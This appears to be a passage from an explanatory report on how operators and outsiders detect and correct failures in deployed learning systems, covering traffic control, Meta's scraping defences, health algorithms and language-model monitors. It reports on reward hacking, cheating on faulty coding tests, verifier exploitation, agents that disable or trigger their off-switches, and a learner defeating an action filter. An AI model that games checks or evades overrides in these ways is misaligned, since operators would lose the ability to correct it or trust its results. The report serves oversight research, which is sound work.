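They report no harm to ordinary users, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on scraping. Days of activity rose by 1.4% on Instagram. But this measure covers every account in the trial, and Meta's classifiers had selected accounts that were probably automated, so scrapers who stayed active could also have raised it. Bug reports rose by 12%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

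At one stage the reward left out the price of text messages, so the system treated them as free and overspent on them. When engineers added the price as a cost, spending on texts fell by 80% with no significant change in scraping.

The system also acted too harshly against people who used Instagram through a phone's web browser. The company noticed signs of this, though Wilson and colleagues don't say how or how quickly. In June 2023 engineers added activity on the mobile website as a separate cost. Activity there rose by 68% and scraping fell by 12%. These figures compare one week with another, because the company considered the problem too urgent to wait for a controlled experiment.

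The learner corrected one failure itself. Engineers accidentally introduced a bug into a check that asked people to upload photos of their face, and some users could not finish it. The measured costs of the check rose, and the learner stopped using the check within two days of the bug's appearance. This worked because the harm raised a cost that the learner already measured.

A system can treat a small group too harshly without changing the overall figures much. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this about "power users", the few people whose heavy but legitimate use looks automated. On Facebook, days of activity fell by 0.43% during the experiment, too little to rule out chance, but locking about 500 daily users out for the full two weeks would produce the same fall.

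Live learning also has a drawback, because the system has to try actions on real people to learn what those actions do. When Meta added a new action on Facebook, the system took about a month to learn when to use it. In the meantime, it stopped less scraping and users spent less time on the site.

### What a public service may lack

Composer's users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour. Public agencies often wait much longer for feedback, as with the tax audits and crash counts described earlier, so a live learner in a public service could repeat a mistake many times before anyone had evidence of it. Fast feedback also mostly measures the proxy. YouTube received clicks immediately but needed months to learn whether ranking poor videos lower kept people watching.

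Customers can complain or leave, and either can cost the company money. A driver held on a motorway ramp can complain but can't choose another road authority, and a resident of an over-policed district can't choose another police force. If people do give up on a public service, the metric may even improve, as it did when callers abandoned the town's fault-reporting line. Complaints and departures also do little to protect people from harms they enjoy at first, such as flattery.

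OpenAI could also reverse its update without anyone else's permission, because it controlled the training and the release and still had the previous version. A city that buys a traffic policy from a supplier may need the supplier's help to change it, and may not have an earlier version to restore. Even a public body that can act alone may be slow to do so. Los Angeles police took eleven months to end LASER after a campaign group's critical report.

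## What can the operator's own monitoring catch?

An operator has the logs and sensors and can run experiments, so it should be able to find a failure before anyone else. But it has to measure something besides the reward, because a failing system keeps the reward high.

Moya, Thornley and Lin prove a version of this for language models in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). In their model, an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and may also accept some wrong ones. If the checker accepts the same answers, training runs the same way and leaves the same record of answers, rewards and network settings, whether all of those answers are correct or many are wrong. A monitor that reads only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both cases, even if the checker's logs are more detailed.

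Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits and wrong digits before them. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

The proof doesn't apply to a monitor with outside knowledge, such as a person who works through some of the answers. An outcome metric also provides outside knowledge, as long as the operator chooses it before launch and collects it in a way the learner can't influence.

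Random checks take less work when failures are common. If 5% of the repairs that a town marks as complete are faulty, 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are faulty, the town needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Moya and colleagues also used such checks in training. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the model, 95.2% of its answers to test prompts were correct. An operator who does this also needs a separate set of checks that is not used in training, because the first set influences what the model learns.

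### How long does it take to establish a harm?

Suppose a learned policy starts adding 10 seconds to the average trip through a district with 50,000 vehicles a day, a total delay of about 139 vehicle-hours daily. The operator tracks the average delay, but weather, roadworks and football matches also affect it. Its standard deviation from day to day is 15 seconds, so an extra 10 seconds on any single day looks normal.

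The operator decides to accept a 1% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting the harm. If the days are independent, the delays roughly follow a normal distribution and long records establish the usual delay, the number of days it needs is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{(2.33 + 1.28) \times 15}{10}\right)^2 \approx 29.3$$

where σ is the standard deviation, δ is the added delay, and the two *z* values come from the normal distribution for a one-sided 1% test and 90% power. The operator therefore needs about 30 days, by which time drivers have lost some 4,170 vehicle-hours.

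| Added delay per vehicle | Vehicle-hours lost each day | Days needed | Vehicle-hours lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 278 | 8 | 2,220 |
| 10 seconds | 139 | 30 | 4,170 |
| 5 seconds | 69 | 118 | 8,190 |
| 2 seconds | 28 | 733 | 20,400 |

If the harm is half as large, the operator must wait four times as long to confirm it, and the total loss by then is twice as large. By the time the operator can confirm a two-second delay, which few drivers would notice, it has caused nearly five times the total loss that a ten-second delay would have caused before being confirmed.

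The 30-day estimate is also optimistic, because traffic on one day resembles traffic on the day before. A correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring days would raise the estimate to about 55 days. Changes in rare outcomes take much longer to detect. With 42 crashes a month, as on the Nashville motorway, a 10% rise would take about 32 months to establish by the same standard, even if crashes were independent and the earlier rate were known exactly.

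A further problem is that a live learner's policy may change during the test. Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, which would be 144 versions in 30 days. A month's average could show that users were worse off, but not which version was responsible.

The calculation assumes a single test on day 30. An operator who repeats the test every morning will get more false alarms than the 1% it planned for. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, is a method from industrial quality control designed for continuous checking. It keeps a running total of bad days:

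$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

Here *x* is the day's average delay, μ is the usual delay and *k* is an allowance, typically half the increase in delay that the operator wants to detect. The operator investigates when the running total *S* passes a threshold *h*. If the usual delay is 60 seconds, the allowance is 5 seconds and the total starts at zero, average delays of 72, 61 and 80 seconds on three successive days bring the total to 7, then 3, then 18.

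With a threshold of 90, a standard approximation gives an average of 17 days to detect the 10-second harm, with a false alarm about every 500 days. Drivers would lose about 2,400 vehicle-hours before the harm was detected. With the same settings, detecting a two-second harm would take about 170 days.

CUSUM can show that delay has risen, but the cause could be a new shopping centre rather than the learner. It also misses any harm that was already present when the operator measured the usual delay. If the operator keeps updating that figure from recent months, CUSUM may miss a gradual rise in delay too.

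### Running two policies side by side

A control group helps to separate the policy's effect from everything else that changes. An operator with 200 junctions might choose 20 at random and keep them on a trusted policy for a year. Rain and holidays affect both groups, so the difference between them varies less than either group's average. If the difference has a standard deviation of 5 seconds instead of 15, the operator can establish a 10-second harm in 4 days and a 2-second harm in 82.

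The control group has to be kept for months because some effects reverse only after that long, as in Facebook's test of its quality measures. The drawback is that people in the group miss any real improvement until the comparison ends.

Control groups can also mislead when road users affect one another. Suppose the learned policy saves drivers 10 seconds at its own junctions by sending queues to neighbouring control junctions, where equally many drivers lose 10 seconds. The comparison shows a 20-second advantage for the learned policy, although drivers as a whole have gained nothing. Assigning whole towns to each policy would reduce this problem, but few operators run enough towns for a precise comparison.

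A *switchback test* avoids it by putting the whole network on one policy at a time. The operator might alternate between the learned and trusted policies by day, in a random order so that neither policy always runs on the same weekdays, and discard data from the first hour after each change, while old queues clear. If daily delay varies by 15 seconds, detecting a 10-second increase takes about 59 days under each policy, or 118 in total. Comparing matching weekdays should shorten the test.

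Switchbacks work badly for harms that persist after the operator changes policies. A parent who stops letting a child walk to school because of the learned policy won't reverse that decision each time the trusted policy returns. The lost walks then count against both policies and partly cancel out in the comparison. The learner also has to stop updating during the test, or the operator will be comparing the trusted policy with one that keeps changing.

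### Limits and breakdowns

Guardrail metrics make the decision to stop easier, because the operator sets the limit before it has results to defend. If a junction's limit on pedestrian waits is 90 seconds, the controller can return to a fixed timetable the first time a wait exceeds it. This can happen within minutes, since nobody has to show that an average has changed.

The learner can still do harm below the limit. If typical waits rise from 30 seconds to 89, no alarm sounds, even though 3,000 pedestrians a day wait about 49 hours longer in total. A second limit, on the average wait, would help. Guardrails also cover only the harms that someone has thought to measure. For example, none of OpenAI's required release tests for GPT-4o measured sycophancy.

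Breaking results down by place and group can reveal harm that an overall average hides. Suppose 49,000 drivers each save 3 seconds and 1,000 drivers from one side street each lose two minutes. Average delay falls by about half a second, so the change looks slightly beneficial. The operator would see the loss by breaking the figures down by street. The same breakdown would expose the simulated policy that held cars on the motorway ramp.

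The operator needs sensors on the side streets, and breaking delays down by disability or income requires data that a traffic authority may not hold. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 50 independent groups are each tested at the 1% level, there is about a 40% chance that luck alone will make at least one look harmed. The operator can make each test stricter to keep the overall risk near 1%, but this raises the 30 days in the earlier example to 53, and delays in small groups usually vary more.

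### Comparing a policy with one that people trust

An operator may have no usable outcome metric for months. Pan and colleagues asked whether the operator could instead detect a bad policy by comparing its actions with those of a trusted policy. To test this, they built a benchmark called *Polynomaly*, with four tasks from their traffic simulations and one from their epidemic simulation.

For each task, the researchers estimated the true reward of policies from networks of different sizes. One of them labelled the policies acceptable, problematic or ambiguous, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. This left 74 policies, 38 of them problematic. The team chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results as the trusted policy. A detector then had to classify the other policies without access to the true reward.

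The detectors run the unknown policy in the simulator and pause at regular intervals, every ten steps for traffic and every step for the epidemic. At each pause they compare *P*, the probabilities with which the unknown policy would choose each action, with *Q*, the probabilities for the trusted policy in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\ln\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

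Another is the *Hellinger distance*, which Pan and colleagues define without the usual square root:

$$H(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

For continuous actions, such as acceleration, integrals replace the sums. Both measures are zero when the policies agree completely. If the trusted epidemic policy would keep the current restrictions with probability 0.8 and tighten them with probability 0.2, and the unknown policy would keep them with probability 0.2 and tighten them with probability 0.8, the first measure is 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.69 and the second is 0.2 out of a maximum of 1.

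The detector then scores the whole run by either the average or the range of the differences. Pan and colleagues report results as *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses.

| Task | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
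| Merge, misweighted reward | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed monitored only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted reward | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

The scores run from 45.2% to 88.9%, and every detector falls below 60% on at least one task. The two detectors based on averages do little better than guessing on the task with the cars held on the ramp, although a person watching the simulation would probably spot the problem quickly. The detector based on the range does better on that task and the epidemic task, but worse on the other three. An operator wouldn't know in advance which detector suited its failure.

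These results are also imprecise. The first task has only 21 pairs, each with one problematic and one acceptable policy, so ranking one more pair correctly would raise the score by almost five percentage points.

Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best *F-1 score*, which combines the share of flagged policies that are problematic with the share of problematic policies flagged. All three detectors reach 0.824 on the first task, but flagging all ten policies would give the same score. Finding the best threshold requires knowing which policies are problematic, so an operator would have to set it some other way.

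The method can show that a policy behaves differently, but not whether the difference is harmful, because a much better policy would also behave differently from an acceptable one. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of measuring how far a language model has moved from an earlier version. A flattering tone may barely affect the overall distance, while a large and useful change would increase it enough to look alarming.

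### Looking inside a large model

A monitor has more to examine in a large language model, including the text the model writes and the numbers its network computes while writing it. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on those numbers.

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, built one for a coding model with 27 billion parameters. They had 103 transcripts of the model attempting programming tasks, many of which had deliberately faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. An AI judge marked the passages where the model was cheating and those where it explicitly declined to. Meek and colleagues averaged the internal numbers for each kind of passage, compared them with the rest of the transcript, and used the results to find a direction *u* that separates cheating from declining. The monitor's score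 for each new word or part of a word is

$$p_t = u^\top h_t$$

where *h* holds the internal numbers at that point. A higher score suggests cheating. The scores were especially volatile shortly before the model cheated, so a monitor that uses only their average might miss the warning. The study covers one model, with few transcripts and labels from a judge that sometimes disagreed with people.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with 173,561 attempts by a smaller coding model. Its best monitor combined internal numbers with simple features of the finished code. Given a cheating attempt and an honest one at the same problem, the monitor scored the cheating attempt higher 99.7% of the time on average. It added only 8 milliseconds of computing time.

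The monitor needed examples of failed attempts to cheat to work well. An agent might delete one test and still fail another, and a monitor trained only on successful exploits would learn to classify that attempt as harmless. In tasks where the agent could edit the tests, monitors trained this way scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at recognising attempts, where 0.5 is chance. Training on all attempts, successful or not, raised the scores to between 0.962 and 0.998. Traffic operators could keep a similar record of near misses. In Nashville, for example, safety guards sometimes override the learned policy, and more frequent overrides could be an early sign of trouble.

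Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 involves cheating, and a monitor catches 95% of those cases but also flags 1% of honest outputs. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 95 that involve cheating and 999 honest ones. Someone has to review all 1,094 alarms, of which only about 9% are correct.

When a detector is used as a training signal, the learner is rewarded for evading it. But Jiang and colleagues found that their monitor stayed accurate when they used it to penalise cheating, and the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. They tested this on one model in one coding environment, so the result may not hold for a more capable learner or a longer training run.

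Monitors do worse when they haven't trained on the same model's behaviour. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, asked general-purpose language models to find cheating in 517 synthetic coding transcripts, 249 of them honest. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several. These are F-1 scores averaged over the cheating and honest transcripts, not the share of cheats caught. The models date from January 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Deshpande and colleagues work for Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems.

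Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to measuring detection delay directly. They trained a language model on scores from an AI judge, plus a bonus when the model showed an irrelevant habit, such as praising its own answer. They tracked the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, as well as the share of high-scoring answers that showed the habit. They dated the start of reward hacking to the first training step at which both measures, after smoothing, passed set thresholds.

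Reward hacking appeared in six of eight training runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. An AI agent then tried to identify the starting step in each run from logs that didn't reveal the bonus. The best version had a total error of 120 steps across the six runs, 82 of them from a single run where the hacking spread gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six runs, and giving them the scores didn't help. The successful agent compared early outputs with late ones before narrowing down the starting step, so its accuracy is better evidence of how well it can reconstruct a failure than of how soon it would have warned anyone.

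All of these monitors were developed for language models, mostly with many labelled examples of cheating. A city has few recorded failures of its traffic controller on which to train one. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes planting loopholes in test environments so that a program can automatically record whether a learner uses them. A city could add a faulty sensor that reads zero whenever cars stop just short of it to its simulator, and check whether the policy learns to stop them there. A policy that doesn't exploit this loophole might still exploit one that nobody planted.

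## How do people outside the operator find a failure?

People affected by a system often know things that its operator doesn't measure. A driver stuck on a motorway ramp knows how long the wait was, and a resident notices when lorries start using the street. To prove that the system is responsible, they also need information that the operator usually holds: how the service worked before, what happened to everyone else, and which metric the designers chose to reward.

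### Complaints and pooled records

In Los Gatos, California, navigation apps sent more drivers along a shortcut than it could handle, and local roads became congested. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) cites a town official's complaint that the apps could not respond fast enough to the overload they had created. The apps are commercial products that predict travel times, and nothing in the account suggests they use reinforcement learning.

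The company might not notice the failure if it checks only whether its users are arriving later than before. Suppose the main road takes ten minutes and an empty side street takes six. If each car that the apps divert in an hour adds one second to everyone's trip along the side street, both routes take ten minutes once 240 cars an hour have switched. The drivers arrive no later than before, so the check would find nothing wrong, even though they have gained nothing and the residents have 240 more cars an hour outside their homes.

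One complaint is weak evidence because it may reflect bad luck. In a *user-led audit*, people pool their records. Suppose that before a learner took over, 2% of trips from a ramp involved a wait of more than five minutes. If 40 drivers each log their next five trips, they should record about four such waits at the old rate. If they record 14, luck is a poor explanation, since it would produce that many in fewer than one in 10,000 such audits.

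This assumes that the drivers travel at different times, since one accident could otherwise delay all of them on the same morning. They must log every trip from the day they join, because people are more likely to join after a bad experience. They also need the 2% figure, which may exist only in the operator's files.

Complaints about ChatGPT's flattery led to a correction within days, but the product had hundreds of millions of users. People also can't complain about a failure they never see. A patient whom a health programme misses gets the same care as before and may not know the programme exists.

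### Journalists, official reviewers and incident databases

When the operator is a public body, public records laws may help outsiders get the files they need. To test crime prediction software in Plainfield, The Markup needed both the software's predictions and the police's crime reports. It published the test about five years after the software made the predictions.

Private companies rarely have to release such records, so journalists often depend on leaks. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in a shorter workshop version of the same paper, recount what the Wall Street Journal learned from internal Facebook documents in autumn 2021. In early 2018, Facebook had changed its newsfeed, which ranks posts partly by predicting how users will react, to favour "meaningful social interactions". The change increased negative and divisive content. Outside researchers had suspected this, but the documents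 confirmed it and showed that executives had known about the effect and accepted it in return for more engagement. The public learned this more than three years after the change.

Facebook was adjusting hundreds of settings several times a day, and a former employee said that even Facebook's own data scientists could no longer link harmful effects to the attempt to promote meaningful interactions.

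Official reviewers can often demand records that journalists have to request. But access doesn't help much if the records are poor, as the Los Angeles Inspector General found about eight years after the police began using their two crime-forecasting programmes. Official statisticians can avoid this problem by collecting their own data. A US government survey, for example, found that most victims of violent crime had not called the police, which police files could not have shown. National surveys like this can expose a weakness in a proxy metric, but they usually include too few people from any one district to test the software that its police use.

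Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, collect public reports of harm so people can look for patterns. Three cities might each receive a dozen complaints about long waits at motorway ramps and treat them as a local problem. If the reports give the supplier and version of the traffic software, someone searching the database could find that all three cities installed the same policy in the same month.

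A database can include only failures that somebody has noticed and linked to an automated system. It also doesn't record how many systems caused no trouble. Ten entries about chatbots and none about traffic signals could reflect what journalists write about rather than which systems do more harm.

### How researchers found bias in a health programme

Outsiders can often show that a system treats groups differently without being able to explain why. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, point out that companies usually keep their algorithms private. Researchers who don't know the training data, objective and method can only guess at the cause of a disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large US academic hospital and had data on all three, and on what later happened to the patients.

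The algorithm was a commercial predictor, not a reinforcement learner. The hospital used it to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It gave each patient a risk score based on the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

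Obermeyer and colleagues linked the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 to their insurance claims and medical records. They then tested whether a given score meant the same thing for both groups:

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{white}]$$

Here *R* is the risk score, *Y* is the outcome of interest and *E* is the average. The algorithm roughly passes this test if *Y* is the cost of care, but fails it if *Y* is health.

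| Measure | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

Black patients at the threshold for automatic selection had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure at any score.

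The cause was the algorithm's target. The manufacturer had trained it to predict the total cost of care, which seems a reasonable proxy for need because sicker people generally cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer patients' difficulty in getting to a doctor, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination. An accurate forecast of cost therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

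The number of chronic illnesses is itself a proxy, because an illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so the count may have missed more of their illnesses and understated the gap.

To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost version and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions version. The chronic-conditions version was somewhat worse at forecasting spending. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost version.

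According to the study's abstract, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This larger figure, the study's best known, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was forecasting, which no algorithm could have known in advance. The 26.7% is therefore a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

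Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* identifies the vendor as Optum. The company called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use much more than cost to select patients. Doctors at this hospital did receive other information, but the enrolment figures suggest it made little difference.

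The health research foundation NIHCM notes that including health status as well as spending in the model can reduce the bias significantly. Finding out how many health systems have made this change, and whether it worked, would require similar access to scores and medical records.

The study came out in October 2019, more than six years after its first records and nearly four years after its last. The algorithm may have been in use before those records began.

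### What a Reward Report contains

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they knew what the algorithm's makers had trained it to predict. Gilbert and colleagues propose that operators record this kind of information in a *Reward Report* and keep updating it after deployment. The report has a six-part template and is meant for reinforcement learners and other models that engineers repeatedly retrain.

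| Part | What the operator records |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when it operates and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the metrics in the reward, the outcome metrics kept out of it, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | The agencies and people affected, how far the system's decisions can be explained, and how to contest them |
| Implementation | How the reward, measurements, algorithm and retraining work |
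| Evaluation | Tests before and after deployment, and the standards the system must meet |
| System maintenance | When the next review is due, what would trigger an earlier one, and a changelog |

The changelog is the main difference from documents that describe a model once, at release. Each entry gives the date of a change and the reason for it. Gilbert and colleagues also want designers to write down what they expect a change to do, so that people can later check whether it did.

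One of their examples uses the real history of MovieLens, a retrained predictor that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997 to recommend films. From February 2003, new users had to rate at least 15 films before they received any recommendations. This took them 6.8 minutes on average, and 12.6% never finished. The designers dropped the rule in November 2014. Testing how accurately the system predicted ratings would have revealed little about the people who gave up.

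### A hypothetical traffic controller

The paper's traffic example is hypothetical, although it builds on a real research simulator called Project Flow. California's transport department, Caltrans, uses a reinforcement learner to prevent stop-and-go traffic near a motorway exit in Oakland and Berkeley. The learner recommends lanes and acceleration to self-driving cars, and Caltrans retrains it every six weeks. Its reward is

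$$r(t) = v_{\text{des}} - |v_{\text{des}} - v(t)| - \alpha \sum_i \max(h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0)$$

where *v* is the speed of traffic, $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, and $h_i$ is the gap in seconds between self-driving car *i* and the vehicle ahead. The learner loses reward for gaps shorter than $h_{\max}$, which is one second, and α is 0.1. If traffic moves at 20 metres per second and two of the cars follow half a second behind the vehicles ahead, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.1 = 19.9. Nothing in the formula concerns the streets beyond the exit.

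The system starts operating on 1 January 2021, and Caltrans agrees to meet officials from Oakland and Berkeley about every six weeks. In April, Caltrans reports that the learner is holding back diesel vehicles near the exit. The officials add diesel traffic to the outcome metrics but do not change the policy, because they have seen no rise in accidents or drivers' complaints. In May, the new metrics show a significant fall in diesel traffic at the exit, and again nobody changes the policy.

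In June, residents near neighbouring Emeryville complain that diesel vehicles on residential streets are causing much more noise and slightly more air pollution. Caltrans checks the changelog and concludes that the learner has been discouraging these vehicles from using the exit. The officials set up a task force to recommend a solution by the second regular meeting, about 12 weeks away.

If the harm began at launch, detecting it took more than five months. The officials had part of the evidence in April, but needed the residents to tell them where the vehicles had gone. The changelog then helped them find the cause quickly. The events are invented, so they illustrate how a Reward Report is supposed to work but are not evidence that it would work in practice. Keeping a report accurate may also be difficult, since even this short example says in one place that officials first recorded the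 diesel problem in version 0.3 and in another that they did so in version 0.4.

### BlenderBot 3 and the question of adoption

The paper's main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022. Meta planned to retrain it on the public's conversations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, but did not market it as a reinforcement learner. Gilbert and colleagues compiled the report from public documents with help from Meta's team.

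Filling in the template exposed gaps in what Meta had published. By January 2023 the company had not announced how often it would retrain the chatbot or what sort of controversy would prompt it to. Users could downvote a reply and explain why, but had no other direct way to contest it. In the completed template, the entries on how to measure the reward and on engineering tricks are blank.

Gilbert and colleagues also doubt that the ratings would reveal most problems. Users marked about 1% of replies as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical or inappropriate, and they liked about 4%. When paid testers used the same kind of feedback, 64.8% of the ratings were good. The public's figures are therefore probably low because people seldom rate replies, and the share of bad replies could be much higher than the share users marked.

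Operators show little sign of having adopted Reward Reports. The project's Reward Reports website links to a template and a contributor guide but lists no operator that maintains a report. This is weak evidence, since a company could use the template privately. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper from the same project, gives certification as the long-term goal. A certification scheme would give operators a stronger reason to write the reports and could have someone outside the operator check them.

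Without such a check, an operator could leave out anything embarrassing. In the traffic example, Caltrans decides whether later versions include changes in the outcome metrics and records of public comments. Emeryville is not represented at the regular meetings, so its residents have to take their complaints to Oakland and Berkeley. The template allows an operator to give a particular group the power to demand an audit, but Emeryville would have had that power from the start only if somebody had foreseen that the diesel vehicles might end up there.

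## How can a learner be corrected while it stays in service?

An operator that has confirmed a harm can rarely repair its cause the same day. The quickest remedies only stop the behaviour, so the operator usually needs a quick remedy first and a slower one later to fix the cause. The times in the table are approximate.

| Remedy | Time needed | What it fixes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
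| Human override | Seconds | The harmful action under way | The policy that chose it |
| Limit on permitted actions | Minutes, if the software allows it | One kind of action | Harm within the limit |
| Freezing updates | Minutes | Further decline in a live learner | Everything it has already learned |
| Rollback | Minutes to a day | The faulty policy | The reward that produced it |
| Changing the reward | Days to weeks | A known gap in the reward | Gaps nobody has noticed |
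| Retraining | Weeks | Habits learned from the old reward | Gaps in the training data |
| Repairing the measurement | Months | A metric that misreports the service | Harm from the years before |

### Human overrides

When a traffic officer overrides a fixed traffic-light policy to let cars out of a side street, the policy does not change, so it will repeat the mistake. If the policy is still learning, the override becomes training data, and repeated overrides can distort what it learns.

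In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. An outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, ignoring the time spent going out, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the outdoor work matters more.

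A learner may also find a way to affect the override. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a test in which an agent can step on a button that disables its off-switch. If a shutdown counts as a return of 0, an agent gains by preventing it when it expects a positive return and by causing it when it expects a negative one. A learner that controls a junction, with a reward of minus the number of stationary vehicles, would therefore gain by causing a shutdown, like the simulated cars that crashed to end their penalties.

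Orseau and Armstrong call an algorithm *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They compare two standard algorithms that keep a table of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the estimated return from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, *Q-learning* updates the table by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]$$

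and *Sarsa* by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\big]$$

where *s′* is the next state and α sets how far one step moves the estimate. Q-learning uses the best next action in the table, whatever happens next. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, even if a person imposed it.

An invented traffic junction, with figures from Orseau and Armstrong's proof, illustrates the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. Normal greens earn 0.9 per step and long greens earn 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, their returns without interruptions are 1.8 and 2. Officers interrupt half of the long greens by imposing a step that earns 0. After the first step of a long green, continuing is worth 2, while the imposed step is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Q-learning always uses the value of continuing, so it values a long green at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and keeps choosing it.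 Sarsa also counts the imposed steps, so its estimate averages no more than 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. That is less than the 1.8 from normal greens, so Sarsa switches to them.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and state that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. The proof covers a table with a finite number of states, not a neural network, and requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state. To ensure this, the system must ignore some presses of the button. Under one schedule that meets the conditions, the share it ignores after *t* steps is *c*/ln *t*, where the designer chooses *c*, up to 1. With *c* at 1 and a step every ten seconds, the junction would still ignore about 7% of presses after four months. A much smaller *c* makes the ignored share negligible but also slows exploration.

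*AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference to *off-policy* learning, in which an algorithm such as Q-learning can learn about one policy while following another. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that this explanation doesn't always hold. A version of Sarsa that updates with the action its own policy would have chosen, instead of the imposed one, ignores overrides as Q-learning does. Methods that try out whole policies and keep whichever earns the most reward have the strongest incentive to avoid overrides. They may favour policies that lead to less supervised situations or choose actions that don't trigger an override. Langlois and Everitt also cite an experiment in which a learner found inputs that defeated an automatic filter on its actions.

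Learning nothing from overrides is desirable only if the reward is right, which Orseau and Armstrong assume. If officers cut the long greens short because pedestrians were stranded, Q-learning will learn nothing from this and keep choosing long greens. Sarsa would choose fewer, but it would also choose fewer if the officers had intervened for a royal visit. Safe interruptibility therefore keeps the override usable without correcting anything, and someone still has to record why each override happened.

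When one server trains a network of junctions together, interruptions at a few may change the policy it learns for the rest, as *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out.

### Limits on actions and on a model's internal numbers

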